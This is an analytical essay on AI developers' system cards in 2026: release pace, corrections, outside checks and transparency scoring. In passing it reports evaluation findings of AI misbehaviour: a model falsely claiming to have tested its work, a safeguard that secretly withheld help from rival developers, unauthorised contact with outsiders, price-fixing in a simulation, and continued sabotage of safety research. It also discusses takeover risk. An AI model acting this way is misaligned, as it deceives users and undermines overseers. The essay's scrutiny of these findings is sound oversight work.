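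Few people probably read a whole card, and the burden grows with the number of releases. Between April 7 and September 22, 2026, Anthropic published at least eight cards, including those for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which came out 12 days apart. The four in the table above total 1,007 pages. Even Mowshowitz, one of the most thorough readers, now concentrates on what is new. He dismissed the training section of the Fable 5.2 card in one sentence, saying it didn't differ meaningfully from earlier versions. Because the chapters keep the same order, regular readers can skip repeated material quickly, but newcomers can't tell which parts are repeated.

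Readers can ask an AI model to search a card for them, but one reviewer found that Fable 5's filters stopped it from discussing its own card.

A long card is less likely to hide important findings when many people are looking for them. Near the start of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that in a narrow set of cases the model would give less help to people developing rival frontier models, without telling them. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of queries. Readers found the passage almost immediately despite the card's length. Many were furious, and people reasonably resented learning about the policy from page 13 of a technical document. Within two days Anthropic had changed the policy so that the system would openly pass such requests to an older model, and it recorded the change in the card's log on June 11.

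A less noticeable mistake in the same card lasted longer. For 16 days, the executive summary rated the risk from misalignment "low", while the full chapter rated it "very low". Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August, so anyone who had read only the June summary would have thought that nothing had changed. Long documents are harder to keep consistent, and errors in the summary do the most damage because readers who are short of time rely on it most. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic doubled the summary from two pages to four while cutting the rest.

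Cutting can also leave readers with less evidence for a risk rating. The Fable 5 card has six pages of examples of the model falling short of human researchers, including one in which it falsely claimed to have tested its work end to end. The corresponding section of the Fable 5.1 card takes about a page, though Anthropic still relied on the comparison with human researchers to rate the risk from automated research.

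The Fable 5 card also has five pages on evaluation awareness, which report what happens when researchers suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test. The Fable 5.1 card has no separate section on this, and cheema found that the Fable 5.2 card lacked this kind of evidence.

So the length of Anthropic's cards is a smaller problem than how Anthropic divides the space in them. If it wants to cut further, it should start with the 40 pages of capability results. Most of those results could move to the launch post without making the release harder to judge, but the scores that support a safety claim should stay in the card.

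## Writing cards when models are released every few weeks

Anthropic released 13 models between February 5 and November 9, 2026, counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one. That is an average of one release every 23 days, compared with one every 55 days in 2025. *Anthropic's large language models*, on systems-analysis.ru, lists a system card for each release up to the end of June, and Anthropic has published one with every release since.

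The table shows the main releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google up to the end of November, with the day of the month in brackets. It leaves out image and voice models, specialised products, and small models that OpenAI added to an existing family.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 (5), Sonnet 4.6 (17) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19) |
| March | | GPT-5.4 (5) | 3.1 Flash-Lite (3) |
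| April | Mythos Preview (7), Opus 4.7 (16) | GPT-5.5 (23) | |
| May | Opus 4.8 (28) | | 3.5 Flash (19) |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9), Sonnet 5 (30) | GPT-5.6, limited preview (26) | |
| July | Opus 5 (24) | | 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (21) |
| August | | | 3.7 Flash (13) |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1), Opus 5.5 (22), Sonnet 5.5 (late in the month) | GPT-6 Astra (3), GPT-6.1 (later in the month) | 3.8 Flash (2) |
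| October | Haiku 5.5 (by the 7th, when Willison (2026) wrote about it) | | Gemini 4 Argon (13) |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9) | GPT-6.2 (17) | 4 Carbon (10), 4 Hydrogen (12), 4 Neon (18) |

OpenAI's releases were about 48 days apart on average, and Google's about 30. Anyone following all three companies saw a new release about every ten days.

Anthropic released its strongest models less often. Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 came out 72 days apart on average. Anthropic judged most of the models in between to be no more capable overall than a model it had already assessed, which is a large part of how it kept up with frequent releases.

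### How long the work takes

Outside testers say more about their schedules than developers do about theirs. METR had ten business days each with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and SecureBio had 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions "multiple weeks" of looking for weaknesses in the safeguards and fixing them, but doesn't say how many.

Trials with human participants take longer than the time participants spend on the task. In the biology trial for Mythos 5.2, teams worked with the model for 16 hours, or two working days, but Anthropic first had to find 32 suitable participants, and graders had to assess the reports afterwards.

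Suppose a model needs two weeks with outside testers, a week for fixes and retesting, and a week for drafting the card and legal review. The last two figures are guesses, and probably low for a document of more than 200 pages. The total of 28 days is already longer than Anthropic's average gap of 23 days between releases, so the company would have to work on more than one card at a time.

METR recorded its observations on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 on September 23, the day after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. In the 47 days before Mythos 5.2 came out, Anthropic also had to finish the card for Haiku 5.5 and probably the one for Sonnet 5.5.

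Overlapping work becomes a problem when it depends on specialists. Experts in biological weapons have to judge the results for every model, and a company can't hire them nearly as quickly as it can buy computing power to run more automated tests.

Some questions take longer to study than the time between releases. METR needed 11 weeks to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic released four models in the 11 weeks before METR published. Such mismatches are one reason to consider Greenblatt's view, in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, that other approaches are better than tying duties to releases.

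### What gives way

When time is short, testers often get an early snapshot of the model. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes an example from May 2025. Outside testers had examined an early snapshot that followed harmful instructions in its system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) far too readily. Anthropic wrote in the card that this problem, which it had not yet fixed in that snapshot, explained most, but not all, of the testers' findings.

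The notes compare this with ordinary audits of computer systems, where finding many problems usually means nobody had time to look for the subtle ones. The comparison seems right, because testers who spend their two weeks documenting a fault the developer already plans to fix learn little about the model customers will get. SecureBio's work on Astra went better because OpenAI supplied an updated variant before launch, and SecureBio could test again.

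Developers also cut the slowest tests. Anthropic (2026) says in its Transparency Hub summaries that it tested Haiku 5.5's biology knowledge only with automated tests, without human experts or participants, because the model was not at the frontier. That is a sensible way to save time on a small model, but a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger in a particular skill. Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test involving RNA sequences. Anthropic acknowledged this result and added that Haiku 5.5 struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

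Developers save the most work by carrying conclusions over from one model to the next. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic (2026) says it assessed the AI research threshold afresh for Mythos 5 because that model was more capable than any before it. For Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, it had relied on its assessment of a stronger earlier model. It later used similar reasoning for Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, bringing the total to at least six of the year's 13 releases.

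Anthropic relied on such a comparison when it chose safeguards for Sonnet 5.5. The model scored 167.93 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, just behind Opus 5.5 at 169.12. Anthropic nevertheless judged it "well below" Opus 5.5 in the skills needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and released it with the lighter biology safeguards it had used for Opus 5. That judgement may well be correct, since Sonnet 5.5 struggled with long, open-ended research tasks. But when the overall scores are this close, readers need good evidence on biology in particular, and a shortened assessment is less likely to provide it.

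Anthropic doesn't carry over its alignment conclusions in the same way. It acknowledges that a less capable model can still be misaligned, and it tested Haiku 5.5 separately for misalignment.

Reusing text also saves time and is mostly harmless. A paragraph about a web crawler doesn't need rewriting every three weeks. But when the wording changes slightly, readers can't tell whether the developer did anything differently. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 lists "user data" among the training data. The summaries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 mention only data that users sent with feedback or bug reports or agreed to let Anthropic train on. Anthropic may have used a wider range of user data for Opus 5.5, or it may have described the same data in fewer words.

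Faster releases sometimes inconvenience customers. Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5 card that it had concentrated on making its filters robust and broad "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and would make them more precise afterwards. This meant more false alarms for people doing legitimate work. If a faster launch requires a compromise, false alarms are better than missed attacks, and Anthropic was open about the choice.

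### Late and missing cards

In 2025, companies sometimes released a model and published the card weeks later, or never.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Card | What the company or its adviser said |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research, a tool that writes research reports | February 2 | February 25 | OpenAI had tested it before the first launch |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Mid-April | The March version was experimental |
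| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| OpenAI's o3-pro | June 10 | None of its own | It used the same underlying model as o3, which had a card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

GPT-4.1, which was released without a system card, attracted the most criticism. TechCrunch (2025) noted that OpenAI had called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability before the UK's AI safety summit in 2023, and had praised them again before the Paris summit in early 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that the cards were the industry's main tool for transparency but that publishing them was voluntary. Soon after the release, two outside teams reported signs that GPT-4.1 was less well aligned than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI might not have found these signs even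 if it had prepared a card, but without one, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had looked for them.

OpenAI and Google each justified a missing or late card with a label they chose themselves, such as "experimental" or "not a frontier model". Customers can't learn anything about a model's risk from either label. People were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, regardless of how Google labeled it.

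The reason for o3-pro was better but still incomplete. The model uses more computing power per question than o3, which can make it more capable, so o3's test results are only a rough guide. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, said that if the company had skipped a full assessment because the results would be much the same, it should say so.

Two months later, OpenAI did explain in its GPT-5 card that it had not repeated most tests on the "pro" setting, which works on a question along several lines at once, because results from the ordinary version were a good guide. It made an exception for biology, where the model was near a threshold and the extra computing power might have pushed it over. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, according to 4o4-ai's *GPT-5.5 system card*, and tested it separately only where the setting could change the risks or the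 safeguards it needed. A few sentences of explanation took OpenAI little effort and let readers challenge its reasons.

In 2026, the three companies in the calendar have had fewer obvious gaps of this kind. California's deadline is probably part of the reason, since a company can no longer easily excuse a late report by calling a public release experimental. The remaining problem is mostly uncertainty about how much documentation a release needs. OpenAI covered GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, and published updates on the smaller GPT-6 models in October.

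Google's releases are harder to judge. Its fullest reports cover Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 Argon, which it developed as new models. Gemini 3.5 came out only as the smaller Flash and Flash-Lite, and it is unclear whether it had the same kind of report. Google built 3 Flash on Gemini 3 Pro, then 3.5 Flash on 3 Flash, and continued through 3.6 and 3.7 to 3.8 Flash in September. A reader worried that small upgrades add up would want 3.8 Flash compared with Gemini 3 Pro, five steps back, as well as with 3.7 Flash.

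Staged releases also mean that some customers can get a model before the public gets its safety report. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected organisations in its Fairwind early-access programme on September 30, and the general release followed on October 13. Google published the safety report in October, after the first customers already had the model. A gap of up to a few weeks matters less when a company knows who its customers are. But outsiders could most usefully raise objections in the weeks before the general release.

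### Corrections after publication

Many of Anthropic's cards begin with a changelog, a dated list of edits. These lists give some idea of what goes wrong when people write long documents quickly.

Anthropic published the Fable 5 card on June 9 and corrected it on June 11. Most of the changes were minor. Anthropic switched to American spelling, credited the Center for AI Safety for its work on a virology test, and corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best in a simulated vending business. It also corrected figures in three sections that were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". That mistake mattered a little more because Fable's safeguards can lower its scores.

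The only substantive change concerned the safeguard that had secretly reduced the model's help to people developing rival frontier models. Anthropic had changed the safeguard, so it rewrote the description throughout the card and deleted a footnote about alignment that no longer applied. It kept an account of the original version in the chapter on model welfare because that version had raised welfare concerns. A new reader can work out the original policy from that account and the changelog.

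The June 11 corrections missed the most important error in the card, the mismatch between "low" risk in the summary and "very low" in the chapter. Few customers could have relied on it, because US government export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to the model from June 12, and general access did not start to return until July 1. But the episode shows that proofreading tends to catch spelling mistakes more readily than contradictions, since a proofreader can check spelling one sentence at a time but has to compare pages that are far apart to find a contradiction.

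The Sonnet 5 card had the opposite problem, with many edits but little new information. In *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, counted 251 modified sentences between two July versions of the card. Nearly all the differences were in spacing, punctuation and page layout. The changelog listed one update, dated July 10, to the section on BrowseComp, a test of how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic added instructions for reproducing the result through its public interface, which helps researchers but doesn't affect the safety findings.

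An older changelog, for the Opus 4.5 card, includes a more important addition. On December 5, 2025, 11 days after the model's release, Anthropic added a paragraph confirming that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and training on it could teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks good, so readers needed this confirmation on release day. The same update corrected a sentence that gave the model's name as "Claude Opus 4", the kind of mistake that happens when people adapt text from an older card.

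None of these edits to Anthropic's cards reversed a decision about a threshold. OpenAI's corrections to the GPT-6 Astra card, which included health scores and a stronger warning about the limits of its tests, were arguably more substantive than most of Anthropic's. Neither company should be judged worse for publishing corrections. A card with no changelog may have no errors, but more likely nobody has checked it or admitted to them.

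### Will cards get worse?

One critic argued in 2026 that system cards will get worse by default. The critic expected AI to speed up research and model releases, leaving companies less time to write each card. Companies would then run more tests on early checkpoints and hand more of the writing to AI.

The critic expects AI drafting to be most dangerous when the AI is barely good enough. Nobody will rely on an AI that writes obviously bad cards, and it's fine to rely on one that writes good cards. But a barely adequate AI can produce a draft that looks finished even though its reasoning is weak, and a team with a deadline will be tempted to accept it.

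Cards will also get harder to check. If AI research moves faster, outsiders will have less time between a card's publication and any catastrophe it failed to predict. Companies will have more technical secrets and guard them more closely, so more of a card's argument will depend on evidence that outsiders can't see.

The critic worries most, though, that companies will have stronger reasons to mislead. If the real danger grows, a company that wants to keep calling it low has to distort the facts more. Governments will also be more worried and more willing to intervene, so a company that honestly reports high risk could lose its lead. It might then want to hide the risk from its own government, foreign governments, the public and even its own employees.

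This doesn't require anyone to lie. The critic thinks that if a company builds an AI that takes over, most of its staff will probably have sincerely believed, on flimsy evidence, that the AI wouldn't. Outsiders who criticize a card in detail could correct such a belief while there is still time to prevent a takeover.

The critic concedes that some developments help. AI can repeat experiments, test variations and read far more transcripts than people can. Companies may put more effort into cards as the cards come to matter more, and governments, rivals and the public will have more reason to check them. The critic still expects the bad effects to outweigh these benefits.

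The record supports the part of the claim about time. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell by more than half in a year, and it now bases many conclusions on earlier models. But Anthropic's outside testers were already testing an unfinished snapshot in May 2025, when releases were much further apart, so testing on early checkpoints predates the faster schedule.

There is less evidence about AI drafting. AI already runs and grades many of the tests, and Claude reviewed Anthropic's alignment assessment of Fable 5.1, so AI contributes to the evidence regardless of who writes the text. The corrections above don't clearly indicate AI authorship, since a tired person could have made any of the mistakes. Errors that read smoothly, such as an old risk rating carried into a new card, are more worrying than a wrong model name because they are harder to spot.

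The evidence on secrecy supports the critic. METR studied AI research at Anthropic, and the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

The record on misleading readers is mixed. OpenAI listed among the main points of its GPT-6 Astra card that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. This was bad publicity, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), an analysis published the next day, mentioned it in the opening paragraph. Anthropic likewise reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in its audit of misaligned behaviour. Companies determined to hide bad news would have left these findings out.

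But neither admission stopped a release. The critic's prediction is about findings that would hurt a company, so the regressions that companies report freely are a weaker test of it. The best test so far is Anthropic's doubtful decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the AI research threshold. It is the kind of case the critic predicts, but one case is too few to establish a pattern.

Using AI to check models also has real benefits, as the critic concedes. For Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. No team of people could have read that many carefully between two releases. However, any blind spot in the AI grader would affect its checks of all the sessions.

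The critic's forecast also doesn't account for companies having become more likely to publish cards since 2025. OpenAI could release GPT-4.1 without one and face few consequences beyond some bad press. The critic does argue that a shoddy card is better than none, and that people who criticise one should be at least as hard on companies that disclose less. Otherwise, the easiest way to avoid criticism would be to publish only what the law requires.

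Nobody has measured whether the cards are getting better or worse. Staufer and colleagues scored reports up to early 2025. Scoring the 2026 cards by the same criteria and comparing the averages would show whether companies now disclose more about their tests. To find out whether the cards have become more misleading, someone would also have to check old risk ratings against what people later learned about the models.

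## How outsiders check a card, and what they have found

In two hours, a reader can check the most important claim in a 200-page system card and find most of the bad news, though 36 seconds per page is too little time to read it all. The 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a good example because several outsiders have published what they found in it.

### A two-hour reading

1. Find the decision (15 minutes). Read the changelog and the summary, and write down each conclusion that the developer used to justify the release. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 does not cross its second biology threshold, but admits that this was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. That admission makes it the claim to check.
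2. Trace it to its evidence (35 minutes). Find the chapter's own conclusion in the contents list and work backwards. The biology conclusion is on page 33, and the tests behind it fill the 14 pages before it. Ask of each test what score would have changed the decision. Also check that the chapter and the summary agree, which on the risk from misalignment they did not.
3. List the regressions (25 minutes). Search for "regression", then for milder wording such as "elevated", "slightly weaker" and "noticeably higher". In the Fable 5 card, this turns up a model that is worse than Mythos Preview at doubting claims of authority it can't verify, and more likely to contact outsiders without permission. Andon Labs, which ran the simulated vending business, found that Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to start fixing prices. The executive summary mentions none of these results.
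4. Check which version each tester had (10 minutes). The introduction usually explains this, and it is short enough to read in full. For the Fable 5 card, the UK AI Security Institute had a pre-release checkpoint of Mythos 5, while Andon Labs had Fable 5.
5. Compare with the previous card (20 minutes). Put the two contents lists side by side, then compare the scores behind the claim from the first step. Small differences may mean nothing. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.5 that its figures for older models come from their latest versions, so they may not match what it published at launch.
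6. Note what disappeared (15 minutes). Look for tests and outside testers that were in the last card but not in this one. The UK institute's alignment tests, for example, are missing from the Fable 5.1 card. The test may have become too easy, the tester may have run out of time, or the result may have been bad, and readers often can't tell which.

A day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic deleted an Opus 4.6 quotation that it had mistakenly attributed to Mythos Preview. It also corrected its account of an outside group's findings to match the group's latest report.

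This procedure shows whether a card is candid and consistent. It can't catch a wrong number that the developer has repeated consistently, because the reader has nothing to compare it with.

### The CAISS analysis

While Fable 5 was still off the market, researchers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared its card more systematically with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, they wanted to know how open the documents were and how much of them an outsider could verify, and did not evaluate the models themselves.

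Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, though it doesn't give a count. Some depend on internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Simula says OpenAI and Google do much the same.

Fable 5's filters also caused a problem for independent testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that requests that set off the filters got no answer through the programming interface most testers used. Testers could count the refusal as a failure or pass the question to the older Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis passed about 8% of the tasks in its index to Opus 4.8. On a test with that share of blocked tasks, the choice of method could change the score by up to eight percentage points. Testers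 without special access couldn't avoid the problem by using Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

CAISS's harshest criticism is that Anthropic reported safety regressions quietly, under reassuring headlines. Its main example is that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. The number comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose results Anthropic included in the card. The institute placed each model partway through a task in which the model had apparently already begun to undermine the research. Mythos 5 continued to undermine it 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When Mythos 5 started the task from the beginning, it never undermined the research.

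Simula leaves out that condition, which makes the result sound worse than it was. It also describes the behaviour as resistance to tests of the model itself, but the institute was testing how the model behaved as an assistant on AI safety research. The institute called the increase noteworthy but was unsure what it meant for real use.

CAISS is still right about where Anthropic put this result. The executive summary omits it, and it appears on page 130 as the last of the institute's four findings, after two that are mostly good news. The criticism is weaker for the other two regressions that Simula lists. In the executive summary, Anthropic used the word "regressions" for conversations about suicide and self-harm, although it first wrote that the models generally performed like earlier ones. On prompt injection, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in Anthropic's coding and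 computer-use tests, and it got the best result yet on an outside benchmark.

CAISS found regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 comparable to those in Anthropic's. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google did about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination (test material getting into the training data), but noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination. A review like this is useful for finding gaps between a headline claim and the underlying data, but it can't establish how dangerous the model is.

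### Scoring what companies disclose

Other reviewers use a fixed list of questions to compare many companies. The best known list is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they built their main model, the model itself, and what happened after release. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Among companies scored in both years, OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

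The fall in scores probably overstates how much less open companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team replaced some indicators, made others stricter, and added four companies, including the two that came last. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven that did so, including OpenAI and Google. The researchers had to compile Anthropic's report themselves. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

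Companies reported many tests, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers of system cards can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization.

The index is already dated because it scored Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, which their developers have since replaced several times. It also measures disclosure, not safety. IBM's score of 95 doesn't make its Granite 3.3 model safer than Claude 4, and a company could earn a point for describing a serious weakness that it hasn't fixed.

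Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, tried to make this kind of scoring cheap. They first reviewed 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

They then automated the scoring. Software searched public sources for documentation on 50 models, and three language models voted on whether each item was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. All 50 cost less than $3. The biggest loss of points was for deceptive behaviour, at 148. Since that item is worth 4 points per model, the share of available points lost was:

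148 / (50 × 4) = 74%

By the same calculation, the models lost 62% of the points for hallucinations and 58% of those for child safety. These are real gaps, but the total scores also depend on the weights. Red-teaming results are worth only one point out of 100, while the model's architecture is worth four, so a developer could leave out red-teaming and hardly lower its score. The scheme is also inconsistent, since Mamirov and colleagues count 23 subsections but list 36. The method quickly finds missing topics across hundreds of models, but it can't distinguish a good test from a bad one described in detail.

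*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the narrower question of whether an outsider can confirm that the model a company is serving is the one it tested for safety. After release, developers can change a model's filters, its standing instructions, or even the model itself without changing its public name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. The study scored nine developers on how they document such changes, using up to 29 questions and public evidence.

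Seven of the nine published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model tested was the one customers use. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 card lists results for "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't specify which of the dated versions available to customers OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest, giving recent models fixed identifiers and stating in the Opus 4.7 card that it had tested the final version. But some dangerous-capability scores in that card were the highest from several internal snapshots.

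One person did all the scoring, and a second checked the evidence for it. The study shows that outsiders would struggle to find out if a company secretly swapped a model after testing, but it doesn't show that any company has done so.

Anyone tempted to rank companies by such scores should look at how far the three studies disagree:

| Company | Wan and colleagues | Mamirov and colleagues | Abraham and Bucknall |
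|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 14% | About 80% | 41% |
| Anthropic | In a middle group averaging 36% | About 80% | 54% |
| Meta | In the same middle group | About 80% | 22% |

Some of the disagreement comes from different models and dates, but most of it probably comes from the questions. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of their points to risks and safety tests, which frontier developers write about at length. The Transparency Index focuses much more on data, computing power and a model's effects after release, which those developers mostly don't disclose.

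### Common reporting formats

Comparing two cards is harder than scoring one. Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful facts about each frontier release onto a card the size of a Pokémon card. They found that two releases can both report many results, but few that compare the models directly. Developers often choose different tests. Even on the same test, they may give the model different tools or more thinking time, or run only some of the tasks.

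*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed attempt to fix this. It presents a reporting format based on 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who run or use evaluations. The format labels each score with the family of tests, the exact test, the part of that test and the scoring rule. For example, a reader can trace a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to accuracy on the advanced problems in one version of the benchmark. The format also records whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and which settings are missing.

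The researchers applied it to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result, so most scores can't be checked against another organisation's. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold 51.9% of the time.

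The live version of the tool shows better disclosure. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer* covers about 135,000 results and finds undisclosed settings in 78% of them. This may not mean that developers have improved, because the collection has changed and 92% of the results come from third parties. In the June study, third parties disclosed more than developers when both reported on the same thing.

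Reuel and colleagues collect most of this information automatically, because developers have rarely been willing to fill in new forms by hand. That makes the format more likely to last than most proposals. Its main limit is that it works best for scores, and many of the judgements that matter most in a system card, such as whether a model could replace a scarce weapons specialist, don't come from a single score. Michael Riegler, who led the CAISS analysis, is one of Reuel's many co-authors, so the two projects aren't fully independent.

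Audit Cards, the format that Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, would add the missing context about the testers, and STREAM would add the reasoning behind the conclusion. Common formats would take the least work of the remedies, because a developer could add all this information without running another test. But a developer can fill in every field truthfully and still have used a test that measures the wrong thing.

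### Tests that outsiders can replay

Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, wants outsiders to be able to rerun tests and confirm the results. Tang points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that open-source testing tools aren't enough for this, because outsiders can't confirm that the tested model is the one they are using, or that the published record of a test is complete.

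Tang compares this with operating systems whose builds anyone can reproduce. Each component has a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes when the contents change. A developer could publish the hash of the model it tested, and customers could compare it with the hash of the model they receive. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts models, already identifies each version by its hash and keeps old versions available.

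Customers of a closed model, however, never receive the file, so they would have to trust the developer to report the right hash unless someone independent could inspect the servers. A hash of the model alone would also not show changes to the filters around it, which can matter just as much for safety.

Contracts are another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either directly or through broad rules about competing products. Cohere restricts it explicitly, although it had the highest percentage score in their study. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith and publish their methods. That should be one of the easier reforms, because developers would only have to tolerate tests that other people pay for.

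Some tests are too dangerous to publish. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the strength of a claim should depend on who can check the evidence. If the evidence is public, the developer could make the claim without qualification. If only approved reviewers can see it in confidence, the developer would have to qualify the claim. If no outsider can see it, the developer could mention the result but not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release.

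They wrote these rules for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but the rules would work well in system cards. Anthropic would have to qualify its judgement about AI research, for instance, because METR saw much of the evidence only in private. The rules would affect even the more open developers. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the release of Mythos Preview the most cooperative case so far, with a public report and independent evaluations, yet outsiders still couldn't reproduce the claims about its safety. The UK institute's later tests of Mythos 5 have the same weakness, because some of the methods relied on technical data that Anthropic doesn't make public.

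### Third-party audits

An auditor with access to a company's internal records could check many things that outsiders can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors assess a developer's systems and practices against agreed standards and verify the developer's claims about safety and security. Both would require deep access to information that isn't public. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but elsewhere in the United States they remain mostly voluntary.

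Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks could arise while a company uses an unreleased model internally. Those risks depend partly on whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. It has an interest in the idea because it has been taking steps to become such an evaluator, but the argument is sound. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic produced stronger evidence about the pace of AI research than its shorter tests of individual models had.

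The main danger is that auditors could approve models whose safety they can't really judge. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises plans that require a company to convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under great pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

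This is a good objection to asking auditors whether a model is safe, but a much weaker one to asking them to check facts. An auditor can find out whether the company released the version it tested, whether it left out bad results, and whether the redacted evidence supports the public summary. Readers currently can't check any of this, and an auditor can do it without a theory of safe AI.

### When criticism rewards silence

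The most effective outside check on the Fable 5 card was the backlash against the hidden safeguard that limited help for rival developers. Fortune (2026) reports that the backlash began within hours of the release. In a statement to WIRED, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the decision to make the safeguard visible but would have preferred Anthropic to stop refusing such requests altogether.

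Readers knew about the safeguard only because Anthropic had disclosed it. If it hadn't, the company might have avoided criticism for months. CAISS likewise took every regression on its list from Anthropic's own card. A company that never invited the UK institute to test its model would not have had to explain the 14% figure.

Companies may already gain little from openness. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the Transparency Index, and suggest that big companies want to avoid a bad score but have little reason to seek a very good one. The Fable 5.1 card no longer included the institute's alignment section after CAISS had criticised how Anthropic presented it. The section was back by November, and nothing shows that the criticism caused its removal, but a company that wanted to avoid more criticism would have had a reason to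 leave it out.

The answer is to penalize companies for withholding information as well. The Transparency Index does this by giving no credit for information that a company withholds. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* warns companies that the tool displays what they did not disclose, and treats each missing detail as "a claim deliberately not made". Individual reviewers who find a regression in one card can look for the same test in competitors' cards and name the companies that didn't report it.

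## Reporting only what changed, and reporting on a calendar

A developer can shorten its release-day document by reporting only what has changed since an earlier card, or by moving its broad argument about risk into a separate report published every few months. OpenAI mostly does the first, and Anthropic has started doing the second. Either way, readers rely on something the developer wrote about an older model.

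### Addenda

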